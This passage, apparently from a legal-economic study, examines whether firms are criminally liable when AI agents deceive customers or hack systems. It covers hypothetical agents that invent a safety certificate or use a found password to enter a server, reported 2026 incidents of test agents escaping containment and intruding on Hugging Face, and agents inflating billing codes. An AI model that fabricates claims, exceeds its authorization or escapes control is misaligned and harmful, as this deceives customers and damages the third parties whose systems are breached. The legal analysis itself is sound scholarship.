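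Suppose the product is worthless and the salesperson knows it, so the crime is clearly contract fraud. The firm receives the money, but nobody in its leadership decided on the lie. If the firm had banned false claims and trained its staff, as Nestlé had, it would very probably not be guilty. Even without those precautions, prosecutors would have to show that the lie expressed the firm's will and not just the salesperson's. They might succeed under the literal test in the 2001 minutes, but the smuggling opinion and the Lanzhou ruling both suggest they would not.

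If the sales director ordered the lie, the firm would face a much greater risk of criminal liability. A director with authority over all sales could be an "authorized person" whose decision counts as the unit's. The firm might still cite the Nestlé ruling, but a company-wide director is harder to separate from the company than two regional managers are.

In Case 2, the salesperson suspects that the AI agent is lying and does not check. Under Article 14, people act intentionally if they know that their conduct will cause harm and let it happen. A salesperson with only a suspicion may not know enough to meet this test, and letting an AI agent mislead customers still falls short of the purpose that contract fraud requires. Whatever the court decided about the salesperson, the firm would almost certainly not be guilty, since no one in charge knew of the lies or had any reason to approve them.

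A firm can avoid conviction in both cases even if it never checked any messages. The market regulator can still fine a business up to 2 million yuan for false or misleading promotion, and it does not have to show that the leadership knew.

### Dropping cases against firms that reform

Chinese prosecutors have tested a more definite reward for compliance. In March 2020, the Supreme People's Procuratorate, which heads the prosecution service, let six local offices drop cases against companies that reformed themselves. It extended the pilot to ten provinces and provincial-level cities in 2021 and to the whole country in April 2022.

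The procuratorate and eight other national bodies set out the conditions for outside inspection in June 2021. The company and the individuals involved had to admit the crime and accept punishment. The company also had to be operating normally, promise to build or improve a compliance program, and agree to inspection. Companies that existed mainly to commit crimes did not qualify, and neither did cases in which employees had used the company's name without permission. The scheme covered unit crimes, as well as crimes by owners, managers and key technical staff that were closely connected with the business.

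Inspectors came from a pool of specialists, including lawyers, accountants and officials. They reviewed the company's compliance plan, checked whether the company had carried it out, and reported to prosecutors. The prosecutors considered the report when deciding whether to charge the company or what sentence to recommend.

In a Shanghai case, the chief technology officer of a technology company had staff use crawlers, programs that automatically collect data, to get around a food delivery platform's defenses. Prosecutors treated this as illegally obtaining computer data. Under third-party inspection, the company reorganized how it handled data, and in 2022 prosecutors dropped the case against both the company and its staff. Many of the same issues would arise if an employee deliberately sent an AI agent to collect a competitor's data.

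By the end of 2022, prosecutors had handled 5,150 compliance cases and used third-party inspection in 3,577 of them. They had decided not to charge 1,498 companies and 3,051 people. Another 67 companies failed inspection, and prosecutors charged them or their managers.

Roughly two people escaped charges for every company that did. Critics objected that managers who had committed crimes were using their companies' reforms to save themselves. Defenders replied that many of the companies were small private businesses that might close if their owners went to prison. Protecting employees' jobs is a fair reason for leniency, but the leniency also benefits the person who had the most control over whether the crime happened. Article 31 normally makes that person liable along with the company, and the pilots weakened this threat.

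Prosecutors also had to work with procedural rules written for other purposes. Article 177 of the Criminal Procedure Law lets them drop a case if the crime is minor and needs no punishment. The law also lets them suspend a charge on conditions, but only for juvenile suspects. These limits made it hard to offer a company that had committed a serious crime anything like an American or British deferred prosecution agreement.

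Many reformers want the legislature to create a separate procedure for companies. The legislature put a revision of the Criminal Procedure Law on its five-year plan in September 2023, but no general power to suspend charges against a company appears to be in force in 2026. A firm that finds its AI agents have been used for fraud can still hope for leniency if it cooperates and reforms, but it has no published promise comparable to the US Department of Justice's promise to decline prosecution.

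### What the May 2026 opinions ask of firms

On May 8, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two economic ministries issued China's first national policy on AI agents, a set of implementation opinions that Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. In the Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that AI agents' autonomy and broad permissions create risks of unauthorized actions and loss of control.

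The agencies want clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions an AI agent may make alone. Users should keep the final say, and the AI agent should not exceed what they authorized. An AI agent that used a password it had found, as in Case 4, would probably violate that limit. The agencies also call for built-in limits on behavior, records for tracing what an AI agent did in important settings, and precautions against online fraud and automated attacks.

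How much this requires depends on the business. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses are allowed and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk work, including office work, they rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An AI agent that sells software would probably count as lower-risk, unless the customers or the product made it sensitive.

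The provision on authority does not distinguish between a firm and the employee who uses an AI agent on its behalf. If the salesperson in Case 1 is the user, leaving the final decision to the user does nothing to stop the lie. The firm would need its own controls on what salespeople can tell the AI agent to do.

These opinions are policy and create no crimes or criminal penalties. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui describes them as a supporting document for the government's wider plan to spread AI and expects later legislation to settle the common legal issues. That plan aims for over 70% adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2027, so firms are under pressure to deploy them. People's Daily's *为何要给"会干活的AI"立规矩?* ("Why Set Rules for AI That Can Do Work?", 2026) lists how to assign responsibility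 among the open questions.

Breaking an administrative rule can sometimes lead to a conviction. Under Article 286-1, also added in 2015, a network service provider commits a crime if it neglects its legal duties to manage network security, refuses a regulator's order to fix the problem, and causes serious consequences. A unit can commit this crime. But the duties must come from laws or administrative regulations, and the May opinions are neither. The opinions could still influence a case indirectly, because a court that inferred a company's will from its rules and policies might consider whether the company had followed official advice.

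More detailed advice followed in July, when a national standards committee issued security guidelines for organizations that deploy or use AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. In a checklist based on those guidelines, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD (2026), advises organizations to define why an agent handles personal data, install it only from official sources, verify the installation files and avoid products with obvious security risks. These steps would help keep out a tampered or insecure agent, but they would do less to stop a salesperson from giving a properly installed one a dishonest instruction.

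Some existing AI rules may not apply to a firm's internal use of AI. The 2023 measures on generative AI do not cover companies that use it internally without offering a service to the public, according to the law firm Han Kun's *汉坤专递* ("Han Kun Newsletter", 2026). An AI agent that writes to customers is less clearly internal than one that summarizes meetings. Local governments are still working out their approach. In October 2026, Beijing said it would explore tiered supervision of AI agents as part of a ten-point plan to promote them, according to Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更"能干"* ("Ten Measures to Make AI Agents More Capable", 2026).

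No Chinese prosecution of a firm over an employee's use of an AI agent appears to have become public. In the closest well-known case, a Shanghai court in 2025 sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit, after users had sexual conversations with its characters. The decision depended on what the developers had built and how they had instructed the model, and it does not settle how a court would treat an employer whose staff misused someone else's AI agent.

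## Harm by an AI agent when no human has a guilty mind

In Case 3, an AI agent invents a safety certificate although the salesperson told it to claim only what the product documents support. In Case 4, an AI agent that a salesperson connected without permission finds a password and uses it to enter a customer's server. No one at the firm intended either result or knew about it. The argument that nobody has committed a crime runs as follows:

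1. Fraud and computer intrusion require a guilty mind.
2. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the law cannot find a guilty mind in it.
3. No employee had a guilty mind either.
4. So nobody committed the underlying crime, and there is nothing to attribute to the firm.

Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (scienter means a guilty mind) gives two examples of how easily this could happen. In the first, a struggling hospital has an AI agent bill the government, with instructions to maximize receipts and obey the law. After some months, the agent starts choosing billing codes that inflate the payments. In the second, a trading firm tells its agent to follow securities law, but the agent learned from an outdated copy of the US Code and concludes that it may place orders it plans to cancel, a way of manipulating prices that Congress explicitly banned in 2010. At worst,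 somebody at each company was careless, which is not enough for either crime.

The argument mostly holds for fraud and computer intrusion in all three countries, but it fails for some other offenses, including one British offense that fits Case 3 quite well.

### Whether an AI agent can count as a person

American courts attribute to a firm what its employees and legal agents do and know, and software is neither. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law that American judges often follow, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the false email in Case 3 is the firm's own statement, but the software that wrote it has no intention that a court could attribute to the firm. In a 2009 civil racketeering case that Mondaq cites, a federal appeals court tied Philip Morris's liability to "the wrongful intent of specific employees."

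The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, leaves slightly more room to treat an AI agent as a person, because its definition of a person ends with the words "legal or other entity." A court would probably read those words in light of the rest of the list, which covers individuals, businesses and public bodies. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent.

In the United Kingdom, the answer depends on the meaning of "person" in section 199, the fraud offense. Its list of associated persons includes agents and anyone else who performs services for the firm, but every entry is a kind of person, and the Interpretation Act 1978 extends "person" only to bodies of persons, such as companies. Even if a court read "person" to include an AI agent, the associated person must also commit a fraud, and the Fraud Act 2006 again requires "a person" who is dishonest. That Act covers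 machines only as targets of fraud, by allowing a false statement submitted to a machine to count.

Chinese law reaches the same result. The criminal code applies to humans and to the kinds of organization listed in Article 30. Under Li Hong's theory, a court could look for the firm's will in its structure and rules without first identifying a guilty employee. But contract fraud requires a purpose of unlawfully keeping someone's property, and that purpose would be hard to infer from an instruction to stick to the product documents.

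Legislators could make AI agents legal persons, but Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, points out that software has no body to jail and no money to pay a fine. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest a less drastic change. They argue that legal intent has never simply described someone's mental state, and that courts infer and impute it to decide who should bear blame and risk. Respondeat superior supports their argument because it gives a company a state of mind the company never had, although existing law takes that state of mind from a human who did have it. A court that no longer required such a human could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional if its logs showed it weighing a lie against the cost of a refund. This would help less with plain errors, which may account for many of the falsehoods in the vending machine emails.

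### Whether an employee was guilty after all

The salesperson in Case 3 presumably knows that AI models sometimes invent facts. That helps prosecutors in England, where fraud requires knowing only that a statement might be untrue, but they would still have to prove dishonesty. Ordinary decent people would not call someone dishonest for using an approved tool and telling it to stay within the documents. General awareness that software makes mistakes would help American prosecutors even less, because wire fraud requires an intent to deceive.

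The legal position changes once someone at the firm learns that the AI agent is making a false claim. Suppose a customer complains that the certificate does not exist, and the sales director reads the complaint but keeps the agent running until the end of the quarter. Prosecutors can then point to a human who knew about the false claim and chose to keep using the agent.

Some lawyers look to the doctrine of innocent agency, under which people are guilty of crimes they commit through someone who doesn't know what is happening. In an English case of 1840, a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a small child found it and gave it to the baby. The court held the mother guilty of murder, although she hadn't planned for the poison to reach the baby that way. By the same reasoning, a salesperson who wants customers deceived could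 be guilty even if the AI agent told a different lie from the one the salesperson had in mind. But innocent agency links someone else's act to a person with a guilty mind, such as the mother, who intended to kill. It therefore doesn't apply to Cases 3 and 4, where no one has a guilty mind.

Collective knowledge does not supply the missing guilty mind either. Even if a court treated the AI agent's log as something the firm knows, there would still be no intent to deceive. English judges refused to add together different people's faults in the litigation over the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* (Bant and Faugno, 2024) also rejects simple addition, because a company is more than the sum of its staff, and because automated processes increasingly do the staff's work.

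### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Tech Policy Press, an outside investigation found that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Meta and Google made similar disclosures. The companies described the intrusions as unintended results of testing.

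These companies develop AI, whereas the firm in the test cases only uses it, but they are useful examples because their legal position should be worse. OpenAI was deliberately testing how well its models could attack computers and had reduced their safeguards, while the salesperson in Case 4 only wanted help with sales. If prosecutors cannot convict OpenAI of computer intrusion, convicting the salesperson's employer will be even harder.

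Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. He is right about the conduct, but the replacement also adds a human who knew what they were doing, which is the element prosecutors lack.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer knowingly or intentionally without authorization. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands.

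Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more optimistic about a charge, because one provision covers a person who "recklessly causes damage." They argue that running a highly capable model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks could be reckless. This is plausible, but the provision still requires intentional access, even when the damage is only reckless. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), which upheld the conviction of a student whose self-spreading program did far more damage than he expected. However, Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended that. The recklessness offense in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is similarly limited to someone who knows that the act is unauthorized.

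Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, offers prosecutors a better argument. He says that only the first company could claim not to have known that AI agents might break into computers. After the third or fourth intrusion, he thinks, another would be at least "knowing." But a company can know that AI agents sometimes do this without knowing that its own is about to. Kajunju's argument would be strongest against a company whose own agents had already done it under the same conditions.

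Federal officials have shown little interest in testing these theories. According to Tucker, FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should spend its resources on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act." Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the Department of Justice would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. No federal charges over the intrusions appear to have been public by early December 2026.

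State officials have used civil law instead. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*), and Delaware later issued a subpoena. California sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI misled the public and that its practices are a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court to order changes and take away the profits. It also wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation (YAC News, 2026, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*). California can argue that the Hugging Face hack was foreseeable without proving that anyone intended it. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

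Instead of suing, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. The customer in Case 4 might make the same choice if its business runs on the firm's software.

### Crimes that need less than a guilty mind

Prosecutors may do better with a different offense. In the UK, the Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 make it a crime for a trader to mislead other businesses through advertising, which includes almost any statement made to promote a product. The offense does not require anyone to know that the statement is false. The firm in Case 3 could be guilty unless it proved that the false claim resulted from something like a mistake or an accident and that it had taken all reasonable precautions. Tesco once escaped a similar charge by blaming its store manager as "another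 person." A firm could not blame an AI agent that way, but it could call the invented certificate a mistake, and the outcome would then depend on how well it had supervised the software.

The United States has strict liability offenses too, mostly in fields such as food and medicine. Shipping a misbranded medical device is a misdemeanor even if nobody knew the label was false. The Supreme Court has twice upheld convictions of senior officers without requiring proof that they knew of the violation, though officers can defend themselves by showing they were powerless to prevent it. Darryl Slabe, writing in Tech Policy Press, notes that the Court has largely confined such offenses to public welfare rules and modest penalties. China's criminal code has no equivalent, because under Article 16 harm caused without intent or negligence is not a crime.

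Negligence and recklessness matter most when someone dies. If the invented certificate persuaded a factory to install unsafe control software and a worker died as a result, a British court could convict the firm of corporate manslaughter for a gross failure in how its senior managers organized the work. American precedents are discouraging for prosecutors. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives had known of the defect and accepted it to save money, but the jury acquitted. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They instead charged the backup driver, who was supposed to monitor the car but had been distracted by a streaming device.

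A legislature can also make poor compliance itself a crime, as the United States has done for banks that willfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. In October 2024, TD Bank's US business pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to fail to maintain such a program, and agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to resolve the criminal case. Its automatic monitoring had left out trillions of dollars of transactions. The offense still requires willfulness, but prosecutors can look for it in what managers knew about the monitoring, even if they knew of no particular criminal customer.

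A similar law for AI agents would suit Case 3, since managers may know that nobody checks the outgoing emails even if they don't know what is in them. Ordinary software companies have no general duty of this kind.

### Treating the AI agent as an employee

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) argues that firms are held responsible for their staff because they control them and profit from their work, and that both reasons apply to software. He would count an algorithm as an employee for liability purposes if the firm has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The AI agent in Case 3 would easily qualify. The one in Case 4 might not, because a firm can hardly control a tool it doesn't know about, and this might give firms a reason to avoid learning about such tools. A court could avoid that result by counting the firm's ability to block such tools as control.

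This settles whose act it was, but not whether anyone had a guilty mind. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) proposes that courts infer the company's mental state from patterns of harmful conduct, whether people or software caused the harm. A court might well find such a pattern in the vending machine agents' repeated false claims about payments, but it could not find one in a single invented certificate.

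Slabe objects that such patterns may be difficult and expensive to prove. He also points out that under this approach the quality of a firm's safeguards would not affect its guilt. The second problem seems more serious, since even a careful firm cannot stop every error its AI agents make. On the other hand, Diamantis's proposal would remove any legal advantage from replacing employees with software, because the firm would answer for both in the same way.

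### Finding intent in the firm's systems

Under the Australian law professor Elise Bant's theory of systems intentionality, companies show their states of mind in the systems, policies and practices they actually follow (Bant 2024, *'Systems Intentionality'*). A court applying this theory to Case 3 would look at the sales targets, the AI agent's instructions, who reviewed its emails and what the firm did about complaints. *Corporate Evil* (Bant 2024) adds that gaps built into a system can be choices. A firm that lets AI agents send thousands of emails that nobody reads may therefore have chosen not to know what they contain.

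Bant's theory would probably not make the firm guilty of fraud the first time its AI agent invented a certificate, because the instructions suggest that the firm wanted honest emails. The case against the firm would be stronger if other AI agents kept copying the claim and the firm kept rewarding the sales. But it is hard to say when a firm that tolerates false claims can be said to intend them. Bant and Faugno acknowledge that no court has yet endorsed the theory, though it has been tried in quasi-judicial proceedings in Australia. The Law Commission did not recommend adopting it immediately in England and Wales, but thought it might be useful for particular offenses in the future.

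### Punishing the failure to prevent harm

Slabe would remove the need to prove intent by adapting the British offense of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. He rejects strict liability because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express, and could discourage useful work.

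His offense is aimed at AI labs. It applies only to a defendant that developed and deployed the system, so a software firm that used another company's AI agent would not be liable under it. A legislature could easily change "and" to "or," but it would then have to decide what precautions are reasonable for a firm that cannot inspect the model. Bant and Faugno object more broadly that failure-to-prevent offenses tend to reduce corporate fault to something like negligence, even when the company's conduct was deliberate. This is a reason to keep ordinary fraud charges available alongside such an offense.

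In *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Zhou Guangquan, a professor at Tsinghua University, argues that under Chinese criminal law, people who design programs and make products should have to gather information about the risks and prepare a reasonable, systematic plan to eliminate them. Liability would not require them to foresee the specific accident. A vague sense of unease would not be enough, but awareness of a low and rather indefinite danger could be. Zhou also wants to limit punishment so that people can take socially accepted risks and rely on others to do their part.

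The duty to gather information is attractive because it means ignorance can itself be a fault. But under Article 15 of the criminal code, negligence is a crime only where the law provides for it, and there is no negligent form of contract fraud or computer intrusion. Zhou's theory could therefore matter after a fatal accident, but it would not make the firm guilty in Case 3 or Case 4.

### The advantage of not knowing

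Legislators have not adopted any of these proposals, so a firm can still reduce its risk of a fraud conviction by not checking what its AI agent writes. Suppose the firm in Case 3 hires a reviewer to read a sample of the AI agent's emails, and the reviewer finds the invented certificate. If the firm stops the AI agent and corrects the claim, it faces little risk. If a manager reads the report and does nothing, prosecutors may be able to show the guilty mind they need. Without the reviewer, customers would have received the same false claims, but there might be nobody to convict.

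Anthropic took this kind of risk when it searched its test records. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three organizations it identified had not noticed the intrusions. On Kajunju's reasoning, what Anthropic learned would make another intrusion harder to excuse. California is also using OpenAI's own records against it. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported 27 incidents.

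Bant and Faugno say that "ignorance is king" under rules that depend on a guilty individual. Diamantis claims that some companies are already automating work to limit their liability, although lower costs would be reason enough for most of them to do so. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they relaxed any safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can be a good defense against a charge of recklessness. This advice is sound if the company acts on the analysis, but the same document could be the best evidence against a company that identifies a danger and ignores it.

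Under the American rule on willful blindness, a firm may lose this protection if it deliberately avoids learning the truth, for example by deleting the AI agent's logs after a complaint. It probably keeps the protection if it just never assigned anyone to read the emails and had no particular reason to suspect them.

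## When liability makes a firm monitor and when it makes it look away

A firm that never reads its AI agents' emails can be safer from prosecution than one that reads them. Legal scholars described the same problem with human employees in the 1990s, and their models show which legal rules give a firm a reason to monitor its staff. The models assume that somebody has committed a crime, so they fit Case 1, where a salesperson orders a lie, much better than Case 3, where no human has a guilty mind.

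### The basic model

Economic models of deterrence, which go back to a 1968 article by Gary Becker, start from the penalty a firm can expect on average:

expected penalty = number of offenses × chance of detection × fine per offense

Suppose salespeople at a software firm use AI agents to commit ten frauds a year when nobody monitors them. The authorities detect 10% of the frauds and fine the firm $10 million for each one they detect. The firm's expected penalty is 10 × 10% × $10 million, or $10 million a year.

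If the firm starts monitoring, some salespeople decide that lying is too risky, and the number of frauds falls to six. But monitoring also produces evidence, so the authorities detect 30% of the remaining frauds. The expected penalty rises to 6 × 30% × $10 million, or $18 million. Monitoring would prevent four frauds but cost the firm an extra $8 million in penalties, so a firm that cares only about money chooses not to monitor.

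*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified this problem. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) calls the fall in offenses the deterrent effect and the greater exposure of the remaining ones the liability enhancement effect. Monitoring can increase exposure even if the firm reports nothing. Prosecutors who suspect a crime can subpoena the firm's records, and a company, unlike a person, cannot invoke the American right against self-incrimination to refuse. Employees who see the results of monitoring may also report them.

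Larger fines do not solve the problem. With a fine of $100 million per fraud, the firm would expect to pay $100 million without monitoring and $180 million with it. Monitoring lowers the expected penalty only if it cuts offenses by a larger factor than it raises the chance of detection. Monitoring triples that chance in this example, so the number of frauds would have to fall to three or fewer.

Monitoring also costs money. If it costs $2 million a year, the firm's total expected costs under three possible rules are as follows.

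| Rule | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine for every firm | $10 million | $20 million |
| Fine 75% lower for firms that monitor | $10 million | $6.5 million |
| Full defense for firms that monitor | $10 million | $2 million |

With a 75% reduction, the expected penalty falls to $4.5 million and the firm monitors, as it would with any reduction above about 56%. The US sentencing credit for a compliance program, which cut the fine range by 60% in the earlier example, would be barely enough.

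These figures exclude the firm's profit from fraud. If the firm made $1 million from each fraud, preventing four would cost it $4 million, more than the $3.5 million it saves by monitoring under the 75% reduction. It would again choose not to monitor.

### What strict liability does better

A full defense gives this firm the strongest reason to monitor, but liability should encourage more than monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman compare strict liability with duty-based liability. Under strict liability, such as respondeat superior, a firm is liable for any employee's crime. Under duty-based liability, such as the British failure-to-prevent offenses, it is liable only if it failed to take required steps.

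Strict liability is usually better at encouraging what Arlen and Kraakman call preventive measures, which make misconduct harder or less rewarding without making it easier to detect. For example, a firm might stop paying commission on sales that customers later cancel. The firm knows more than any court about which pay plans tempt its staff into misconduct, and if it has to pay for the harm, it will use that knowledge. Under a duty-based rule, a court would have to work out which plans were unreasonable, and that is difficult because the same bonus can reward both hard work and fraud.

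Shavell (2018) similarly argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that a construction firm that must pay for any crane accident may replace an old crane with a safer one. A firm that pays only when it is negligent may keep the old crane, because nobody could easily prove that it needed a new one. A strictly liable firm might likewise switch to a more honest AI model even if no court would have found it unreasonable to keep the old one.

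Duty-based liability is better than strict liability at encouraging monitoring, investigation and reporting, which Arlen and Kraakman call policing measures. It removes the penalty for exposing crimes and makes a firm's threats to monitor more believable. In their example, a securities firm tells its brokers that it records their calls, but the brokers cannot tell whether anyone listens. If they behave because they believe someone does, a strictly liable firm can save money by not listening. The brokers can work this out, so the threat may not deter them. Under a duty-based rule, the firm needs to show a court that it listened, so the brokers have more reason to believe that it does.

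### Careful firms that do too much

Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) uses driving to illustrate another weakness of a duty-based rule. Drivers who are liable only when careless will drive carefully, but they will not drive less, because they are not liable for the pedestrians that careful drivers still sometimes hit. Careful taxi companies similarly charge fares that leave out the cost of accidents, so people take too many taxis.

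The number of AI agents the software firm deploys is the equivalent of miles driven. Suppose each fraud costs customers $3 million, and doubling the number of agents would double both the frauds and the cost of monitoring. If the firm monitors, frauds would rise from six to twelve, and customers would lose another $18 million. With a full defense, the firm would pay only another $2 million for monitoring. It would therefore double its agents for any extra profit above $2 million, although the expansion benefits society only if it is worth more than $20 million.

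Shavell's argument is weaker when the victims are the seller's own customers and understand the risk. Diners who know how often a restaurant causes food poisoning will take that risk into account when deciding whether to eat there. But customers cannot allow for the risk that a seller invented its safety certificate if they believe the certificate exists. Buyers might eventually learn to distrust all sales emails written by AI agents, but then honest firms would lose business too.

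### Mixed rules

Arlen and Kraakman favor mixed rules, which keep a firm liable for every offense but penalize it more heavily if it failed to monitor, investigate or report. In the version they think most widely useful, a firm that did its duty pays a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection under good monitoring. In the example, this is $3 million divided by 30%, or $10 million. A firm that did not monitor pays a higher fine, which could be the harm divided by the chance of detection without monitoring. This would be $3 million divided by 10%, or $30 million.

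Without monitoring, the firm now expects to pay 10 × 10% × $30 million, or $30 million. With monitoring, it expects to pay $20 million ($18 million in fines and $2 million for the monitoring), so it monitors. Its expected fines also equal the harm to customers, so it has a reason to limit how many AI agents it deploys.

The 75% discount also made the firm monitor, but left it paying an expected $4.5 million for $18 million of harm. Arlen and Kraakman's rule raises the fine for firms that don't monitor, whereas the discount cut a fine that was already too low. Their rule is politically harder to adopt, since prosecutors can offer a discount without asking the legislature for larger penalties.

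The gap between the two fines must also be large enough to make a firm report a fraud it has already found, when reporting can no longer deter that fraud. A firm that reports pays $10 million for certain, while one that stays silent pays $30 million if caught. The firm will stay silent if it thinks the authorities have less than a one-in-three chance of finding out. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, therefore argue that firms need substantial rewards that they can get only by self-reporting and cooperating.

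Luskin would object that a mixed rule still punishes a firm that did everything right. Arlen and Kraakman leave open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal, but they mention the option of making the lower penalty civil and the higher one criminal. A careful firm would then pay for the harm without being convicted of a crime, which seems a good answer to Luskin's complaint about blame. British law is fairly close to this, because a firm acquitted of failing to prevent fraud may still have to compensate its customers. But ordinary damages cover only the losses of customers who discover the fraud and sue, so if customers discover 30% of frauds, the firm pays for about 30% of the harm.

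American law resembles a mixed rule in practice, because firms that monitor and report can get lower fines or avoid charges. But Arlen and Kraakman concluded in 1997 that the Sentencing Guidelines did not create the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. They also doubted that one set of rules could suit every corporate crime.

### Bad judges and programs for show

Duty-based and mixed rules depend on courts or prosecutors recognizing good monitoring. If the software firm thinks a court will accept its program only half the time, a full defense is worth no more to it than a 50% discount, which is too little to make it monitor. Arlen and Kraakman admit that uncertainty can distort firms' behavior even if courts are right on average. They reply that a vague duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. They also expect courts to judge equipment,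 such as tape recorders, more accurately than human diligence. A court could therefore tell fairly easily whether a firm kept its AI agents' logs, but less easily how carefully anyone read them.

Firms can take advantage of a court's difficulty in telling an ineffective program from a real one. Suppose a program consists of a handbook and an annual training video, costs $500,000, and has no effect on the number of frauds or the chance of detection. If the court mistakes it for a real program and grants the 75% reduction, the firm's total cost is $3 million, less than half the cost with real monitoring.

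Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, offers an explanation of how such programs come to satisfy the law. Legislators leave the law incomplete, and others fill in the details as they implement and enforce it. The affected businesses and the lawyers and other professionals who sell compliance services have the most at stake, so they have a motive to steer the standard in their favor. As a result, a program can meet the accepted standard even if it is only for show.

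Even a real compliance program may be weak evidence of what a firm wants from its staff. Arlen and Kornhauser point out that a firm can train employees to obey the law while giving them so much work that they have no time to think about ethics. It can also keep high performers who break the rules. They therefore reject a full compliance defense and would hold firms liable for all employee misconduct, with penalties high enough that misconduct is never profitable. A firm could still fake a program to get a lower penalty, but it would pay something for the frauds the program failed to prevent.

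### Managers who do not pay the fine

In the model so far, the firm is a single decision-maker. In a large public company, managers decide how much to spend on monitoring, but shareholders bear most of the fine. *Taking Compliance Seriously* argues that paying executives in stock makes this mismatch worse. The benefits of compliance arrive over many years, but managers care about the share price only until they expect to sell their stock. A sales director who plans to leave next year benefits from the contracts that AI agents win this year, and may be gone before a customer discovers that an agent lied.

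Spindler (2017), in *Vicarious Liability for Managerial Myopia*, is more optimistic. In his model, shareholders decide whether to pay a short-sighted manager in stock, knowing that stock encourages both effort and false reporting. Fining the firm makes false reporting expensive for the shareholders, and he finds that these fines alone can achieve the optimal level of deterrence.

Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, show how shareholders' control over pay can have the opposite effect. They assume that fines are too low to make misconduct unprofitable. Shareholders then want some misconduct, and if the government fines managers personally, the company can restore the managers' incentive for misconduct by giving them more stock or insuring them against the fines. These results are compatible with Spindler's. Shareholders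 use pay to encourage whatever is profitable, so the outcome depends on whether misconduct is still profitable after the fine.

Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, thinks that managers are important targets for the law because of their leverage over employees, but that civil liability and pay arrangements have only limited effects on them. Arlen and Kraakman accept that managers' interests weaken corporate liability, but think this is true of every version of it. They would keep the mixed rule for the firm and add incentives for individuals, such as liability for supervisors or rewards for whistleblowers.

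### When a discount increases the harm

Admati and colleagues also challenge the case for discounts. In one of their numerical examples, the authorities have a 40% chance of detecting a company's misconduct in each period. The company can get a 40% discount on the fine by adopting a program that raises this chance to 60%. The program shortens the expected duration of the misconduct by a third. But the discount makes misconduct more profitable, so the company nearly triples the level of misconduct while it lasts, and the total harm rises by about 22%. If the law required the program without offering a discount, the harm would fall by about 28%.

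The result depends on the size of the original fine. Halving that fine makes the discount worth less to the company, so misconduct increases by much less and the shorter duration outweighs the increase. The discounted program then reduces total harm by about 17%. If the fine is halved again, the company does not adopt the program.

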